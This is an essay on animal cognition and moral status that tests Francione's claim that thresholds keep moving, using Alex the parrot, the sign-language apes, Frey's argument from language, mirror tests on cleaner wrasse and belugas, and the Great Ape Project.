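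Pepperberg and Carey spent almost a year teaching Alex to say "seven" and "eight" when he saw the numerals, without showing him seven or eight of anything. They then taught him that seven is more than six and eight is more than seven. From this training alone, the new words could have meant ten and twenty. When they showed him sets of seven and eight objects, he named them correctly on the first trials. Alex was one bird, and with only two new words to choose between, he could have got some answers right by luck, so the result would be more secure if a second parrot repeated it.

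### Who asked the parrot for more

Carey comes closest to Francione's sceptic, because she had a standard she expected an animal to fail. *Absence perception and the philosophy of zero* summarises her requirements for a concept of number as a list of numerals, which may begin as a meaningless chant, and an understanding that the numerals stand for the sizes of collections. She helped design the test that Alex passed and co-authored the paper reporting the result.

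Pepperberg asked more of Alex than anyone else did. At the end of her 2006 review, she listed what he still had to show, including subtraction, an ordered list of number words that he could both say and understand, and the use of "none" as a true numeral. Each harder test allowed her to credit him with more than the one before, and she wasn't looking for a reason to deny him anything.

Many of the stricter requirements were first written for children. Developmental psychologists' full definition of counting requires a child to say number words in a fixed order, give each object one word, keep track of the objects already counted, and know that the last word gives the total. Two-year-olds also fail to meet this definition, and nobody concludes that they matter less. The psychologists who drew up the list are unlikely to have been deciding whom to protect.

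Pepperberg (2012), in *Numerical abilities of grey parrots*, mentions researchers who thought that animals without human language understand exact quantities only up to about four. Alex reached eight, but his result doesn't refute their view, because he had learned dozens of English words. Pepperberg thinks the words helped, and has argued that learning symbols may let an animal do things with numbers that it otherwise couldn't.

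*Columban Simulation Project 2.0*, a 2020 article about pigeons and monkeys, takes a less open-minded view. It says that counting is "obviously" out of animals' reach because they have no language. If counting means attaching words to things, an animal without words fails by definition, and no experiment with pigeons could change that. Francione objects to this kind of requirement, though this one concerns the meaning of "counting" and has no bearing on how we should treat pigeons.

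The same is true of every other requirement in Alex's history. They were scientific requirements, meant to settle whether a parrot has a concept of number. Under a moral requirement, people would owe a parrot some protection only if it had such a concept. In *Ethics and the Science of Animal Minds*, the philosopher Colin Allen (2006) gives examples of the properties on which philosophers have based moral status: feelings such as pain and suffering, wanting things or having interests, and, most demanding, the ability to reason, reflect on oneself, cooperate with others and deceive them. He doesn't claim that the list is complete, but arithmetic would be an odd addition. The demand for double-digit numbers is best read as Francione's satire. The lawyer Steven Wise did use Alex's abilities in a moral argument, but in the parrot's favour.

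Francione could answer that grey parrots were property before Alex learned to add and still are. He would be right, but that shows people ignoring an ability rather than demanding more of it.

### Washoe, Nim and Kanzi

Syntax is a better example for Francione, because philosophers have tied language to moral status. But philosophers asked for more than words long before any ape learned to sign. Descartes wrote in 1637 that magpies and parrots can utter words but can't show that they are thinking what they say, and he took this as evidence that animals have no reason at all. In 1957 Noam Chomsky put the rules of sentence structure at the centre of linguistics. When the psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner began teaching American Sign Language to a young chimpanzee called Washoe in 1966, anyone who had read Chomsky could have predicted that linguists would ask about her grammar.

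Benz-Schwarzburg and Knight (2011), in *Cognitive Relatives yet Moral Strangers?*, report that Washoe had mastered about 250 signs by the time she died in 2007. She taught some of them to her adopted son, Loulis, and two other chimpanzees. Other apes combined signs or symbols in ways nobody had taught them, such as "white" and "tiger" for a zebra. But an ape that produces "white" and "tiger" may be naming a kind of animal or making two separate remarks. In 1970, the psychologist Roger Brown, who studied how children learn to talk, asked whether the order of Washoe's signs meant anything. By the end of the decade, other critics were arguing that her apparent skill owed more to the way people had taught her.

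Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, tried to settle the matter with a chimpanzee he named Nim Chimpsky. The pun shows that he had Chomsky's standard in mind from the start, and he hoped Nim would meet it. In *Can an Ape Create a Sentence?* (1979), Terrace and colleagues analysed more than 19,000 of Nim's sign combinations. The results looked good at first. Nim tended to put certain signs, such as "more", in certain positions, and neither memorised phrases nor simple habits of position explained the pattern.

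The team then studied the videotapes and found that most of Nim's signing followed a prompt from his teacher, and that he interrupted far more than a child does. Unlike a child's sentences, his combinations didn't get longer as he grew older. The longest had sixteen signs, nearly all of them repetitions of "give", "orange", "me" and "eat". Terrace and colleagues thought they saw the same thing in films of other signing apes, including Washoe.

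People have disagreed about this case ever since. Defenders of the other apes objected that Nim had too many teachers and was taught in a bare room, so his failure might be weak evidence about chimpanzees in general. They may well be right, but Terrace still didn't move a threshold. He stated the requirement first, wanted Nim to meet it and reported that Nim hadn't.

Kanzi, a bonobo, did better. The psychologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh had been trying to teach his adoptive mother to communicate by pressing symbols on a keyboard, and Kanzi learned the symbols by watching. He also came to understand a good deal of spoken English. In 1993 Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues published a study comparing him with a two-year-old girl named Alia on the same 660 spoken requests, many of them deliberately odd so that habit wouldn't help. Kanzi carried out about 72% correctly and Alia about 66%. In many of the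 trials the speaker stayed out of sight, so Kanzi couldn't rely on visual cues as Clever Hans had.

Critics pointed out that a listener can often guess a request from the words alone. If the words are "put", "key" and "refrigerator", there is only one sensible thing to do. A fairer test of grammar uses pairs of requests whose meanings differ only because the same words are in a different order, and Kanzi did well on those too. But when the linguist Robert Truswell reanalyzed the 1993 data in 2017, he found that Kanzi usually dealt with only one item when asked to fetch two joined by "and", while Alia usually managed both. He argued that Kanzi heard the words in order but didn't group them into phrases.

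Truswell used the same sentences and compared the same two subjects. Linguists had used "syntax" to mean grouping words into phrases since the 1950s, so anyone could have stated that requirement before an ape learned to sign. The critics of ape language therefore have a fairly good defense against the charge that they added another demand after an ape had already succeeded.

In Francione's example, a chimpanzee has an extensive vocabulary "beyond doubt" before anyone asks her for syntax. Historically, people disputed apes' vocabulary and syntax together, and the disputes about the chimpanzee Nim were partly about whether he meant anything by his signs.

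The British psychologist Euan Macphail fits Francione's description better. In *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, Pepperberg (2020) looks back at Macphail's 1987 essay and explains that he found no difference in intelligence among nonhuman species but made an exception for humans because of language, particularly syntax. He thought that most of the trained animals had only associated objects with symbols and that, since they couldn't create new sentences, their successes did not raise their intellectual level.

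Pepperberg complains that Macphail barely mentioned Louis Herman's work on dolphins. Herman had trained dolphins to obey instructions of up to five words, including new ones, such as an order to take the hoop on the right to the frisbee at the top. The dolphins also noticed when two nouns changed places. Pepperberg accepts that following such rules is only a simple form of syntax, but says that anyone who explains it away as a chain of associations would have to explain away much of human language too. Macphail may have been unfair to the dolphins, but the dispute was about intelligence, and he drew no conclusion from it about what people may do to them.

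### Recursion and the calls of wild apes

In 2002 Marc Hauser, Chomsky and Tecumseh Fitch proposed that recursion alone might separate human language from everything other animals do. Recursion is the ability to put a phrase inside another phrase of the same kind, as in "the dog that the cat that the boy fed chased ran away". Four years later Timothy Gentner and colleagues trained starlings to tell apart sequences of birdsong, some with a pattern that seemed to require recursion. Critics replied that a starling could pass by comparing how many sounds of each type it had heard. In 2022 a German group reported that crows could peck out nested pairs of brackets, which led to a similar argument about whether a simpler rule would explain the result.

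The requirement for language did move, from words to word order to recursion, partly because animals had done well. Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch listed many parts of language that other species share and looked for whatever remained. Scientists who want to know what is unique to humans have to rule out each ability they find in another species and look at the next one. This is fair to the animals because the question was always how humans differ from them.

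Someone who argues that humans deserve special protection because of whatever abilities make them unique is using a criterion that no animal can ever meet, since an ability stops counting as soon as an animal shows it. This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A scientist legitimately asks what makes humans unique, and someone else uses the latest answer in a moral argument. This seems a more likely account of the game Francione describes than a public that keeps inventing excuses. It also strengthens his case in one way, because such a criterion excludes animals by definition, whatever they can do.

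Such a person has to explain why recursion matters morally, which would be hard even if recursion were unique to humans. Pepperberg notes that some human languages may lack complex embedding altogether, although linguists dispute the evidence. If a small community's language turned out to have no phrases inside phrases, nobody would suggest that its members had lost their rights.

Recent research on wild apes has returned to the simpler question of whether their own calls combine to make new meanings. In *Extensive compositionality in wild bonobos* (2025), Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend recorded 700 calls and call combinations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. For each, they noted about 300 details, such as whether the caller was feeding or travelling and what the others did next. They then used a method from linguistics that estimates a word's meaning from the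 words that occur near it. Four types of combination had meanings related to the meanings of their parts. In three of the four, one call seemed to modify the other, as "bad" modifies "dancer" in "bad dancer", which describes someone who dances badly but need not be a bad person.

A few weeks later, Cédric Girard-Buttoz and colleagues published a similar study of chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Ivory Coast, *Versatile use of chimpanzee call combinations promotes meaning expansion* (2025). They analysed more than 4,000 recordings and found that some pairs of calls added the two meanings together, some narrowed one of them down, and others meant something that neither call meant by itself.

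These studies avoid the objection that discredited the claims about Nim, because no teacher was prompting the apes. A sceptic will say that the combinations are short and that the researchers inferred their meanings from the circumstances. The sceptic will also want to play the calls back to other apes to see whether they react to the combination as the proposed meaning predicts. This is a reasonable demand for more evidence. Researchers had already used that method on monkeys, and it could just as easily strengthen the apes' case as weaken it.

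### Whether a better test is a raised threshold

A defender of capacity-based criteria can draw a general reply from these cases. Naming the colour of six blocks matters only as evidence of an ability that people can't observe directly. If that evidence turns out to be weak, asking for better evidence doesn't change the ability that the criterion requires, just as a second blood test doesn't change what it means to have diabetes.

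Allen's account of how ethicists use science shows where this reply applies. He finds that writers on both sides argue that moral status depends on some property, look at the scientific evidence that animals have it, and draw their conclusion. Choosing the property is a moral question, and assessing the evidence is a scientific one. People raise a threshold only if they change the property or require more of it. A stricter experiment affects the evidence that animals meet the threshold, but leaves the threshold where it was. On this account, the whole history of Alex and most of the history of the signing apes concerns the evidence.

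Allen also thinks scientists have good reason to be demanding. The properties that interest ethicists, such as consciousness and desire, don't pass easily through scientific review. Familiarity with an animal isn't enough to establish them, since many people are convinced that their pets are psychic. But he thinks that while doubts based on a theory of what evidence would count deserve an answer, doubts that no evidence could ever remove have no place in science.

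Most of the doubts about Alex pass Allen's test. Carey could say exactly what would change her mind, but the philosopher Michael Dummett could not. Nelson (2019), in *What Frege asked Alex the parrot*, describes Dummett's example of a dog that stands its ground against one attacker but runs from two or more. Dummett denied that the dog has any concept of number and added that "no canine behavior is conceivable that would warrant the attribution". His reason was that human language cannot express precisely what the dog recognises. But no behaviour could satisfy his requirement, so it can't be defended as a request for better evidence.

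Another difficulty gives Francione more support. Allen points out that however many similarities researchers find between an animal and a human, a closer look will always reveal differences that might be relevant, so a careful sceptic can always raise another honest question. This does little harm in a laboratory, where the question can stay open. Outside it, people go on using the animal in the meantime, so how much evidence they require has moral consequences even when the criterion stays the same. A doctor who isn't sure whether a patient can feel the operation gives an anaesthetic without waiting for certainty. A defender of capacity-based criteria can insist on good evidence, but must also explain how people should treat animals until that evidence is available.

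Allen quotes the 2005 New Scientist essay in which Francione charges that research on animal minds strengthens the old way of thinking, and says he doesn't endorse the argument. He finds its appeal to Darwin too crude to capture what scientists disagree about, and he thinks Francione either exaggerates the harm done by people who study animal minds or counts too many kinds of experiment as part of that field.

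Allen grants that ethicists who like science should explain why they need more of it. The researchers he knows who study animal minds are no more likely to be vegetarians than other academics. He suspects that a problem with concepts, not a shortage of facts, holds back the moral progress some ethicists hope for. He even wonders whether reading about animals as objects of study makes people feel superior to them, though he treats this as a question to investigate. His disagreement with Francione is therefore smaller than it seems, since both doubt that evidence of another parrot's intelligence will change how people behave.

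### Frey on language and interests

The late American philosopher R. G. Frey gave language a much larger role. In *Interests and Rights* (1980), he argued that animals have no interests of the kind that could give them rights, and he reached this conclusion through a series of claims about desire and belief:

1. A being has interests in the relevant sense only if it can want things.
2. To want something, it must have some belief, for example that it doesn't have the thing already.
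3. To believe something is to believe that a certain sentence is true.
4. Animals have no language, so they can't believe that any sentence is true.
5. So animals have no beliefs or desires, and therefore no interests.

Frey's example was a book collector who wants a Gutenberg Bible because he believes that his collection lacks one. Frey took this to mean that the collector believes the sentence "My collection lacks a Gutenberg Bible" to be true. A cat can't believe a sentence to be true, however it behaves at a closed door.

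Frey's argument is a more serious challenge to Francione than anything about parrots or syntax. Francione defines a sentient being as one who prefers, desires or wants, and Frey denies that animals do any of these things. Frey also can't be accused of raising a threshold, because he chose language on the grounds that wanting is impossible without it, not because humans are good at it. In his view, a being without language has nothing for morality to protect. The ability to fly couldn't replace language in this argument, since nobody thinks that wanting depends on flight.

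The weak point is Frey's claim that beliefs require sentences. The collector's belief seems to be about his books, and an English collector and a German one can share it without having a sentence in common. The American philosopher Tom Regan raised another problem in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983). A child learning the word "ball" has to notice that people say it when a ball is present, and it is hard to see how she could do this without already having beliefs. If children have beliefs before they have sentences, then beliefs don't require sentences, and Frey has no reason left to deny that cats have beliefs.

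The claim that wanting depends on belief also looks doubtful in simple cases. A dog with a burned paw wants the pain to stop, and it doesn't need a belief about its pains to want that. Frey later accepted that animals who have experiences have moral standing. He still ranked their lives below those of most humans, and he drew some uncomfortable conclusions about impaired people from that ranking.

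If Frey was right about sentences, though, Alex and the signing apes would matter a great deal, because they might be the only animals with beliefs. Besides having a vocabulary, they would have to grasp that what they said could be true or false. Benz-Schwarzburg and Knight discuss a similar requirement in Alex's case. To know that you have made a mistake, you need a correct thought about an earlier, false one. They conclude that Alex could modify an answer when he received more information but couldn't, strictly speaking, correct it. He would probably have failed Frey's standard, as would a great many small children.

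The philosopher Robert Brandom has a related standard for concepts, which Nelson applies to Alex. Brandom compares a parrot that says "red" when it sees red things to a thermostat. To have the concept, the parrot would have to know what follows from calling something red, for instance that it isn't green. Nelson accepts this requirement for the sake of argument and replies with the logician Gottlob Frege's point that "How many?" always means "How many of what?" The number of things on a tray depends on whether you count keys or blue keys. Alex could answer such questions, so he must have connected the number with the kind of thing he was counting, and in Nelson's view that is a connection between concepts.

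Nelson then considers the objection that Alex made too few connections of this sort to have real concepts, and answers it with the comprehension tests. The objection does sound like a demand for double-digit numbers, because the requirement was for some connections, and once Alex has some, they aren't enough. Nelson also observes that when scientists credit an animal with some mental ability, philosophers often respond that it isn't what belief or thought really is. The word "really" can let them raise the requirement.

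Demanding cognitive thresholds are sometimes applied fairly. When researchers showed that pigeons could sort photographs with trees from photographs without them, Allen and Hauser objected that a person could learn to pick out the distributors from a heap of car parts by their shape without knowing what a distributor is. They held humans and pigeons to the same standard. Brandom's requirement also applies to everyone, and he allows that beings very different from humans might meet it. But he leaves open how many connections are enough, and that vagueness would be a serious fault if anyone made moral status depend on the answer.

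### Animals that meet part of the standard

Benz-Schwarzburg and Knight review evidence on animal culture, language and theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to oneself and others. They then ask what follows once animals have at least part of what people long cited as the reason for treating them differently. They object to narrow definitions of these abilities. Reducing language to grammar, or culture to advanced technology, excludes every animal, but it also excludes people who are still learning the ability or have lost it.

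Their best evidence comes from tests on children. In a standard test of theory of mind, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a green cupboard, and his mother moves it to a blue one while he is out. Most three-year-olds say that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard, where the chocolate actually is. More than 80% of five-year-olds say the green one. For years, many psychologists took this to mean that younger children had no theory of mind. Others suspected that the test was too hard for reasons unrelated to theory of mind, and when they designed one without words, even fifteen-month-olds seemed to expect people to act on false beliefs.

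This supports the reply that tests are only evidence, because here a better test made it easier to qualify. It also gives a way to check whether psychologists treat animals fairly. When children failed, psychologists looked for a test that suited children. Francione would have good reason to complain if they only ever looked for harder tests when animals passed, but they also looked for a test that suited chimpanzees. Brian Hare and colleagues let a low-ranking chimpanzee compete with a dominant one for hidden food, which chimpanzees care about. The low-ranking animals avoided food that the dominant one had watched someone hide and went for food that it hadn't seen. Researchers still disagree about what this proves.

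Benz-Schwarzburg and Knight argue from such findings that consistency requires people to give similar weight to similar degrees of mental complexity in animals. Societies recognise young children and people with dementia as persons, although they have only some of the abilities of a healthy adult. They think consistency may mean basic rights for great apes and dolphins, including freedom from captivity in zoos and from use in medical research. They report that the growing evidence has so far changed the way people treat animals "very little".

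Their argument works best against someone who really based the difference between humans and animals on language and now discovers that language comes in degrees. That person has to accept that the apes qualify or explain why only the complete set of abilities counts. Someone who always required full grammar can say that Washoe never had it, but that requirement also excludes most two-year-olds, and it needs a better defence than having stayed the same.

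Francione would accept their criticism of all-or-nothing definitions but reject the conclusion they draw from it. If moral weight increases by degrees with mental complexity, there is no single threshold to raise, but animals are still ranked by their mental abilities. Apes and dolphins rank near the top, as he predicted in 2005. Alex would have gained a little moral weight each time he passed a test, while a hen who learned no English would have gained none. Yet she can suffer as Alex could, and Francione thinks she has the same claim not to be anyone's property.

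## Recognising oneself in a mirror

Kant thought that animals lack self-awareness, and for a long time nobody had a way to test this. In 1970 the American psychologist Gordon Gallup published a test. According to *Simian Selves* (Shmuely 2026), a history of how such research reached the courts, he put a mirror in front of the cages of four wild-born chimpanzees for ten days. He then anaesthetised them and dabbed an odourless, non-irritating red dye above one eyebrow and behind one ear, where they could see it only in the mirror. When the chimpanzees woke and looked in the mirror, they reached for the marks. Monkeys did not. Gallup concluded that the chimpanzees recognised themselves, because an animal that takes its reflection for a stranger has no reason to touch its own forehead.

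Few species have passed the mark test since, and in most of those that have, most individuals fail. Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, give pass rates of about 40% for 97 chimpanzees, 50% for six orangutans and 30% for 15 gorillas. One of three Asian elephants passed, and lawyers later tried to free this elephant, Happy, through the courts. Two of five magpies passed, but a later attempt to repeat the result failed. All four bottlenose dolphins passed, but because dolphins have no hands, researchers count turning the marked part of the body towards the mirror as a pass. About 65% of human infants pass by eighteen months, and some never do.

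Gorillas were a puzzle because they ignored the marks in study after study, although they are more closely related to humans than orangutans are. Koko, whom people had raised and taught to sign, was an exception. The biologist Daniel Povinelli suggested that gorillas had lost the ability to recognise themselves as they evolved, and that Koko's unusual upbringing had restored it. Another explanation was that gorillas avoid looking each other in the face, so a mirror test suits them poorly. Later, Xebo, who grew up among other gorillas at Barcelona Zoo, also recognised himself.

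Upbringing also affects whether chimpanzees recognise themselves in a mirror. Gallup found that chimpanzees reared in isolation showed no sign of doing so. Shmuely considers it circular to demand an ability from captive animals when it depends on company that captivity may have denied them.

### A fish that scrapes its throat

The cleaner wrasse is a reef fish, up to about 15 centimetres long, that eats parasites off the skin of larger fish. It notices small dark spots and, like many fish, rubs itself against rocks to remove irritants. Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019), in *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, therefore thought it might be able to take the mark test without hands.

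Researchers gave ten wild-caught wrasses a mirror each. Seven attacked their reflections at first, but the fighting had stopped by the seventh day. Meanwhile, the fish had begun to do things that nobody had recorded in the species, such as swimming upside down towards the mirror. They didn't do this when they saw another wrasse through glass. Apes go through a similar stage, called contingency testing because the animal seems to be checking whether the reflection moves when it does.

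The team then injected a small brown mark under the skin of eight fish, four of them on the throat. Three of those four scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank or a rock, 37 times in all. None did so when the mark was transparent, or when a sheet covered the mirror. A wrasse normally removes a parasite from another fish by biting it, so a fish reacting by instinct should have bitten the mirror. When the researchers put brown marks on the glass, the fish left them alone.

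Kohda and colleagues thought the wrasses had perceived the reflection as their own body, but that this took less than self-awareness, so they did not conclude that the fish were self-aware. They argued, however, that the same result must mean the same thing in every species. Scientists had counted scraping as self-directed in dolphins, and refusing to count it in fish would risk "moving goal posts". If Kohda and colleagues were right, Gallup could no longer infer self-awareness from a pass in chimpanzees and deny it to the fish.

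Reviewers disagreed about the paper, and its academic editor, the primatologist Frans de Waal, published a commentary beside it, *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness* (2019). He pointed out that an injection under the skin may hurt or itch. The fish didn't scrape at a transparent mark, so the feeling alone wasn't enough, but perhaps they needed to feel the mark as well as see it. Macaques fail the ordinary test, yet those with head implants have used mirrors to groom around the implants. Scraping is also a common movement in fish, whereas chimpanzees do things at a mirror that are much harder to misinterpret. De Waal had watched them use his sunglasses to inspect their own teeth. He put the wrasse at the level of monkeys, not apes.

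De Waal, though, argued that every animal needs some concept of itself. A monkey, for example, has to know whether a branch will bear its weight. He argued that self-awareness may develop in layers. Capuchin monkeys fail the mark test, but in one experiment females made about 38 times as much eye contact with their reflection as with an unfamiliar monkey, so they didn't treat the reflection as a stranger, even though they may not have recognised themselves.

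In Hakai Magazine's *Is This Fish Self-Aware?*, Gallup objected to the use of marks that look like parasites. He also suggested to National Geographic that the wrasse might be signalling to what it took for another fish. Gallup and Anderson argued in *Self-Recognition in Animals* (2020) that only humans and some great apes had given convincing evidence of recognising themselves. They asked for repeated studies in which a reasonable number of animals passed, and for further experiments to rule out other explanations.

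Kohda's laboratory carried out many of these experiments. In the 2022 paper, new experimenters repeated the test and all 14 fish scraped at the brown mark. Six of the 14 also received blue and green marks in the same place, and ignored them. The team injected the mark deeper in six other fish, where it would probably irritate, and those fish scraped with or without a mirror. This makes it less likely that the ordinary mark itched. Another six wrasses, which had already passed the test, saw a marked neighbour through glass and didn't scrape, which suggests that scraping isn't a signal to other fish. Moving the mirror didn't restart the wrasses' fighting, although it had done so with two macaques.

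Gallup had marked two chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror, and neither inspected its mark in the first thirty minutes. When Kohda and colleagues marked nine wrasses that had also never seen a mirror, five scraped their throats within two hours. They scraped less often than fish that were used to mirrors, but they started surprisingly soon if a fish needs days to work out what a mirror shows. The researchers admitted that sceptics could use this result against them.

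### Photographs and fast learners

The psychologist Alain Morin objected that an animal might pass the mark test merely by matching the movements it sees with the movements it feels. He distinguishes awareness of one's visible body and behaviour from awareness of one's inner life. Photographs prevent such matching because they don't move. Kohda and colleagues (2023), in *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, tested wrasses with pictures of themselves and of strangers. Before the fish had seen a mirror, they attacked both. Afterwards they mostly stopped attacking pictures of their own face, even when the researchers had put it on a stranger's body.

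The team also showed unmarked fish a photograph of themselves with a brown spot on the throat. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, report that the fish then scraped their own throats, but didn't when the photograph was of a stranger. A fish might not attack a face it has grown used to, such as a neighbour's, but familiarity explains the scraping much less well. The researchers conclude that a wrasse has a mental image of its own face, and they count this as the inner kind of self-awareness. Someone could accept that it has this image and still doubt that the image tells us much about a fish's inner life.

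In November 2025 the same laboratory returned to the awkward result. Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, marked nine wrasses before they had seen a mirror, and six scraped within two hours. This time the researchers counted the speed in the fish's favour, arguing that a fish that recognises itself so quickly must already have had a sense of self. Because the upside-down swimming and similar behaviour came after the first scrape, they now think the fish had already recognised themselves and were exploring how the mirror worked. Some fish carried bits of shrimp up beside the mirror, dropped them and followed the reflection down.

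The people defending the wrasse have changed their position too. In 2019 they said that passing the mirror test didn't show self-awareness, but by 2025 they said that it did. The photographs gave them a reason for the change. They also came to regard failure as weak evidence, because wrasses ignore blue and green marks, and other animals may also ignore marks that mean nothing to them. That is sensible up to a point, but if only passes count, the test can never provide evidence that an animal lacks self-awareness. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary do acknowledge a difficult case. Marmosets that could use a mirror to find food tried to eat a spot of chocolate cream off their reflection, which suggests that they hadn't recognised themselves.

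*Putzerlippfisch erkennt sich im Spiegel* (late November 2026), an article in the Swiss animal magazine Tierwelt, reports the result in six of nine fish but still describes the interpretation as disputed.

### Correction or unwillingness

Perhaps scientists were content with the mark test when apes and elephants passed it, and became strict only when a fish did. Or perhaps they were checking a surprising result, as anyone would check bathroom scales that showed a kitten weighing as much as a man. But people already know roughly what kittens weigh, whereas how much self-awareness a fish has is in dispute. Surprise is therefore a reason to re-examine the result, but not to reject it.

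De Waal's main objection, that the mark was not purely visual, rests on a requirement that predates the experiments on wrasses. In 1970 Gallup chose a dye that didn't irritate, because a chimpanzee that felt the mark could have touched it without recognising itself. The requirement that the mark be purely visual follows from the purpose of the test, and nobody invented it to exclude wrasses.

Apes faced the same scrutiny to some extent. De Waal mentions critics who attributed the apes' behaviour to the anaesthetic, and others who trained pigeons to imitate the behaviour that counts as passing. Gallup doubts the evidence for dolphins, elephants and magpies as well as for fish. Morin, according to Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, thinks that not even chimpanzees have given conclusive proof of inner self-awareness. He also holds that this kind of self-awareness requires speech, which would exclude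 every animal whatever it did at a mirror. If he means that as a finding, he needs evidence that speech is necessary, which a better experiment on fish can't provide.

In other ways the wrasse has been judged more strictly than the chimpanzee. Sceptics put great weight on how mirror-naive fish ought to behave, but the figures for chimpanzees came from two animals that Gallup watched for half an hour. Kohda and colleagues knew of no comparable data for other species. Researchers could mark a larger group of mirror-naive apes, watch them for two hours, and then test them with the photographs. If the apes did no better than the wrasses and critics still credited only the apes, it would be hard to argue that the critics were correcting the test.

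A recent study gives some grounds for suspicion. In *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales*, Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from 2001 of four belugas at the New York Aquarium. Two took little interest in the mirror. Of the two that the researchers marked, Maris passed none of her tests, and Natasha passed one of the 13 that they could analyse. In that session she turned the mark behind her right ear towards the mirror on 12 of 14 visits. Mildener and colleagues take this as evidence that belugas can recognise themselves. They say that the wrasse has shown the ability only "to some extent", although by the 2025 count 37 of 38 wrasses had passed with a brown mark.

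Mildener and colleagues cite other behaviour besides the mark test. Both whales blew bubbles and bit them in front of the mirror, rolled over and brought toys to it. De Waal found this variety lacking in the fish. But reading bubble-biting as self-inspection takes some generosity, and he complained that the wrasse study needed generous readings. This suggests that researchers find it easier to believe in self-awareness when the animal is a mammal with a large brain, though it doesn't show that Gallup does, since he has been strict with nearly everyone.

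The dispute over the mirror test is about what a fish knows, and nobody in it proposed protecting wrasses if they passed. Shmuely describes an older episode in which people did replace one requirement with another. In 1859 the anatomist Richard Owen claimed that only human brains had a structure called the hippocampus minor, which he linked to special mental powers. Thomas Huxley showed that apes have it too, and people who wanted a firm difference between humans and other animals turned to emotions and cognition, which are harder to measure. This looks much more like the shifting of thresholds that Francione describes, although Owen was classifying species, not deciding how to treat them.

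### Whether pain requires a self

Francione's argument doesn't depend on any animal passing the mark test. He has compared recognising oneself in a mirror with recognising one's own scent on a bush, and researchers have since tested dogs on something close to the second. In a study De Waal cites, dogs spent longer sniffing their own urine with a new smell added than sniffing either the urine or the new smell alone. But Francione would object just as much if dogs had to pass that test before people stopped owning them.

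In *Introduction to Animal Rights*, and again in his 2004 essay on property and persons, Francione also makes the bolder claim that any sentient being must have some self-awareness. He argues that a being in pain is aware that it, and not somebody else, is the one in pain. A dog with a thorn in her paw, for example, attends to her own paw. If Francione is right, nobody can deny a sentient animal moral status on the grounds that it lacks self-awareness.

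Much of this fits what the mirror researchers say. De Waal thinks every animal needs a concept of itself, and Kohda and colleagues say that anything that moves must have a basic notion of its own size and shape, or it would bump into things. The philosopher David DeGrazia distinguishes four types of self-awareness, and thinks that narrative identity, the understanding of one's life as a story, is the most likely to be exclusively human. So an animal may lack one type and have another. But keeping track of one's body does not obviously involve awareness, since a sleeper can roll away from the edge of the bed without being aware of anything.

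The reply to Francione is that although every pain is somebody's, feeling pain doesn't require representing oneself as the one who feels it. When a nurse pricks a newborn's heel, the baby can feel pain without thinking that it is happening to her and not to the baby in the next cot.

Francione could answer that he may mean only that pain is unpleasant for the one who has it, which is true and doesn't require a thought. But people who make self-awareness a condition of full moral status usually mean the ability to think about oneself, and they won't accept that a dog meets the condition because her paw hurts. Francione would have lowered the threshold by using "self-awareness" in a weaker sense. He would still have to show that the ability to think about oneself is irrelevant to whether people may use the dog, which he argues separately.

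The claim is also risky for Francione. If pain requires self-awareness, anyone who doubts that a hen is self-aware has a reason to doubt that she feels pain. Frey's argument had the same structure, with language in place of self-awareness. A similar answer works here, since a dog can presumably want a pain to stop without any idea of herself. Francione would do better to accept the reply and say that the pain matters anyway.

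## Great apes and elephants in laboratories and courts

Francione claims that animals can never win the game of special characteristics. The "never" is the boldest part of this claim, and it is easiest to test where people already agree that an animal has the abilities in question and must decide how to respond. Great apes and elephants provide the best cases because campaigners have spent more than thirty years asking governments and judges to act on the evidence about their minds.

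### The declaration Francione signed

In 1993 the philosophers Paola Cavalieri and Peter Singer published *The Great Ape Project*, a book of essays by philosophers and scientists. It opens with a declaration that chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans belong with humans in a "community of equals", with rights to life, liberty and freedom from torture. Every contributor, including Francione, signed the declaration.

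Cavalieri's 2015 paper *The Meaning of the Great Ape Project* calls the book's case an ad hominem argument, meaning one that starts from premises its opponents already accept. Western ethics had treated reason, self-awareness and language as the marks of full moral status, and had reserved that status for humans on the assumption that only humans had them. The contributors disputed that assumption without challenging the criterion itself. One of their examples was Chantek, an orangutan who had learned to sign. He stole an eraser, pretended to swallow it and signed that he had eaten it, while keeping it in his cheek. Someone can cite evidence like this without believing that deceit or language is what really matters, because the argument only requires that its opponents believe it.

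Francione's chapter, *Personhood, Property and Legal Competence* (1993), gave the argument a legal form. In American law, even the most lenient test of equal protection forbids irrational classifications. Francione took a list of fifteen attributes of a person from the bioethicist Joseph Fletcher, including self-awareness, a sense of the future, curiosity and concern for others. He wrote that nobody could any longer doubt that great apes, except foetuses and perhaps the very young and the senile, have all fifteen. He argued that counting a corporation as a person but not a gorilla was therefore as irrational as classifying people by hair colour. He would draw the line at sentience himself, but he conceded that people were not irrational merely because they drew it elsewhere.

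By 2006 he regretted taking part. He argued in his post on The Abolitionist Approach that such campaigns mislead people about other species. A leaflet about the friendships and griefs of chimpanzees can lead readers to infer that rats have none, although he was certain that rats have complex social lives, which a shoebox-sized cage frustrates. He also thought it dangerous to argue about which animal suffers more. People had defended experiments on chimpanzees by claiming that humans suffer more, and the campaigners were now making the same kind of comparison between chimpanzees and other animals. He likened the project to a human rights movement that tried to win rights for the "smarter" humans first.

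Cavalieri answers by quoting Francione's own earlier chapter, which said the case for apes was powerful because it asked people to admit only those beings whose exclusion would be completely irrational. She adds that other critics had the opposite fear from Francione's. De Waal warned that once apes had equal status on such grounds, there would be no way to keep out cockroaches. Her main reply is that reform happens in steps. It began to seem obvious that profoundly disabled children had a claim to education only after there were schools for children with mild mental disabilities. She regards apes as a similar first step.

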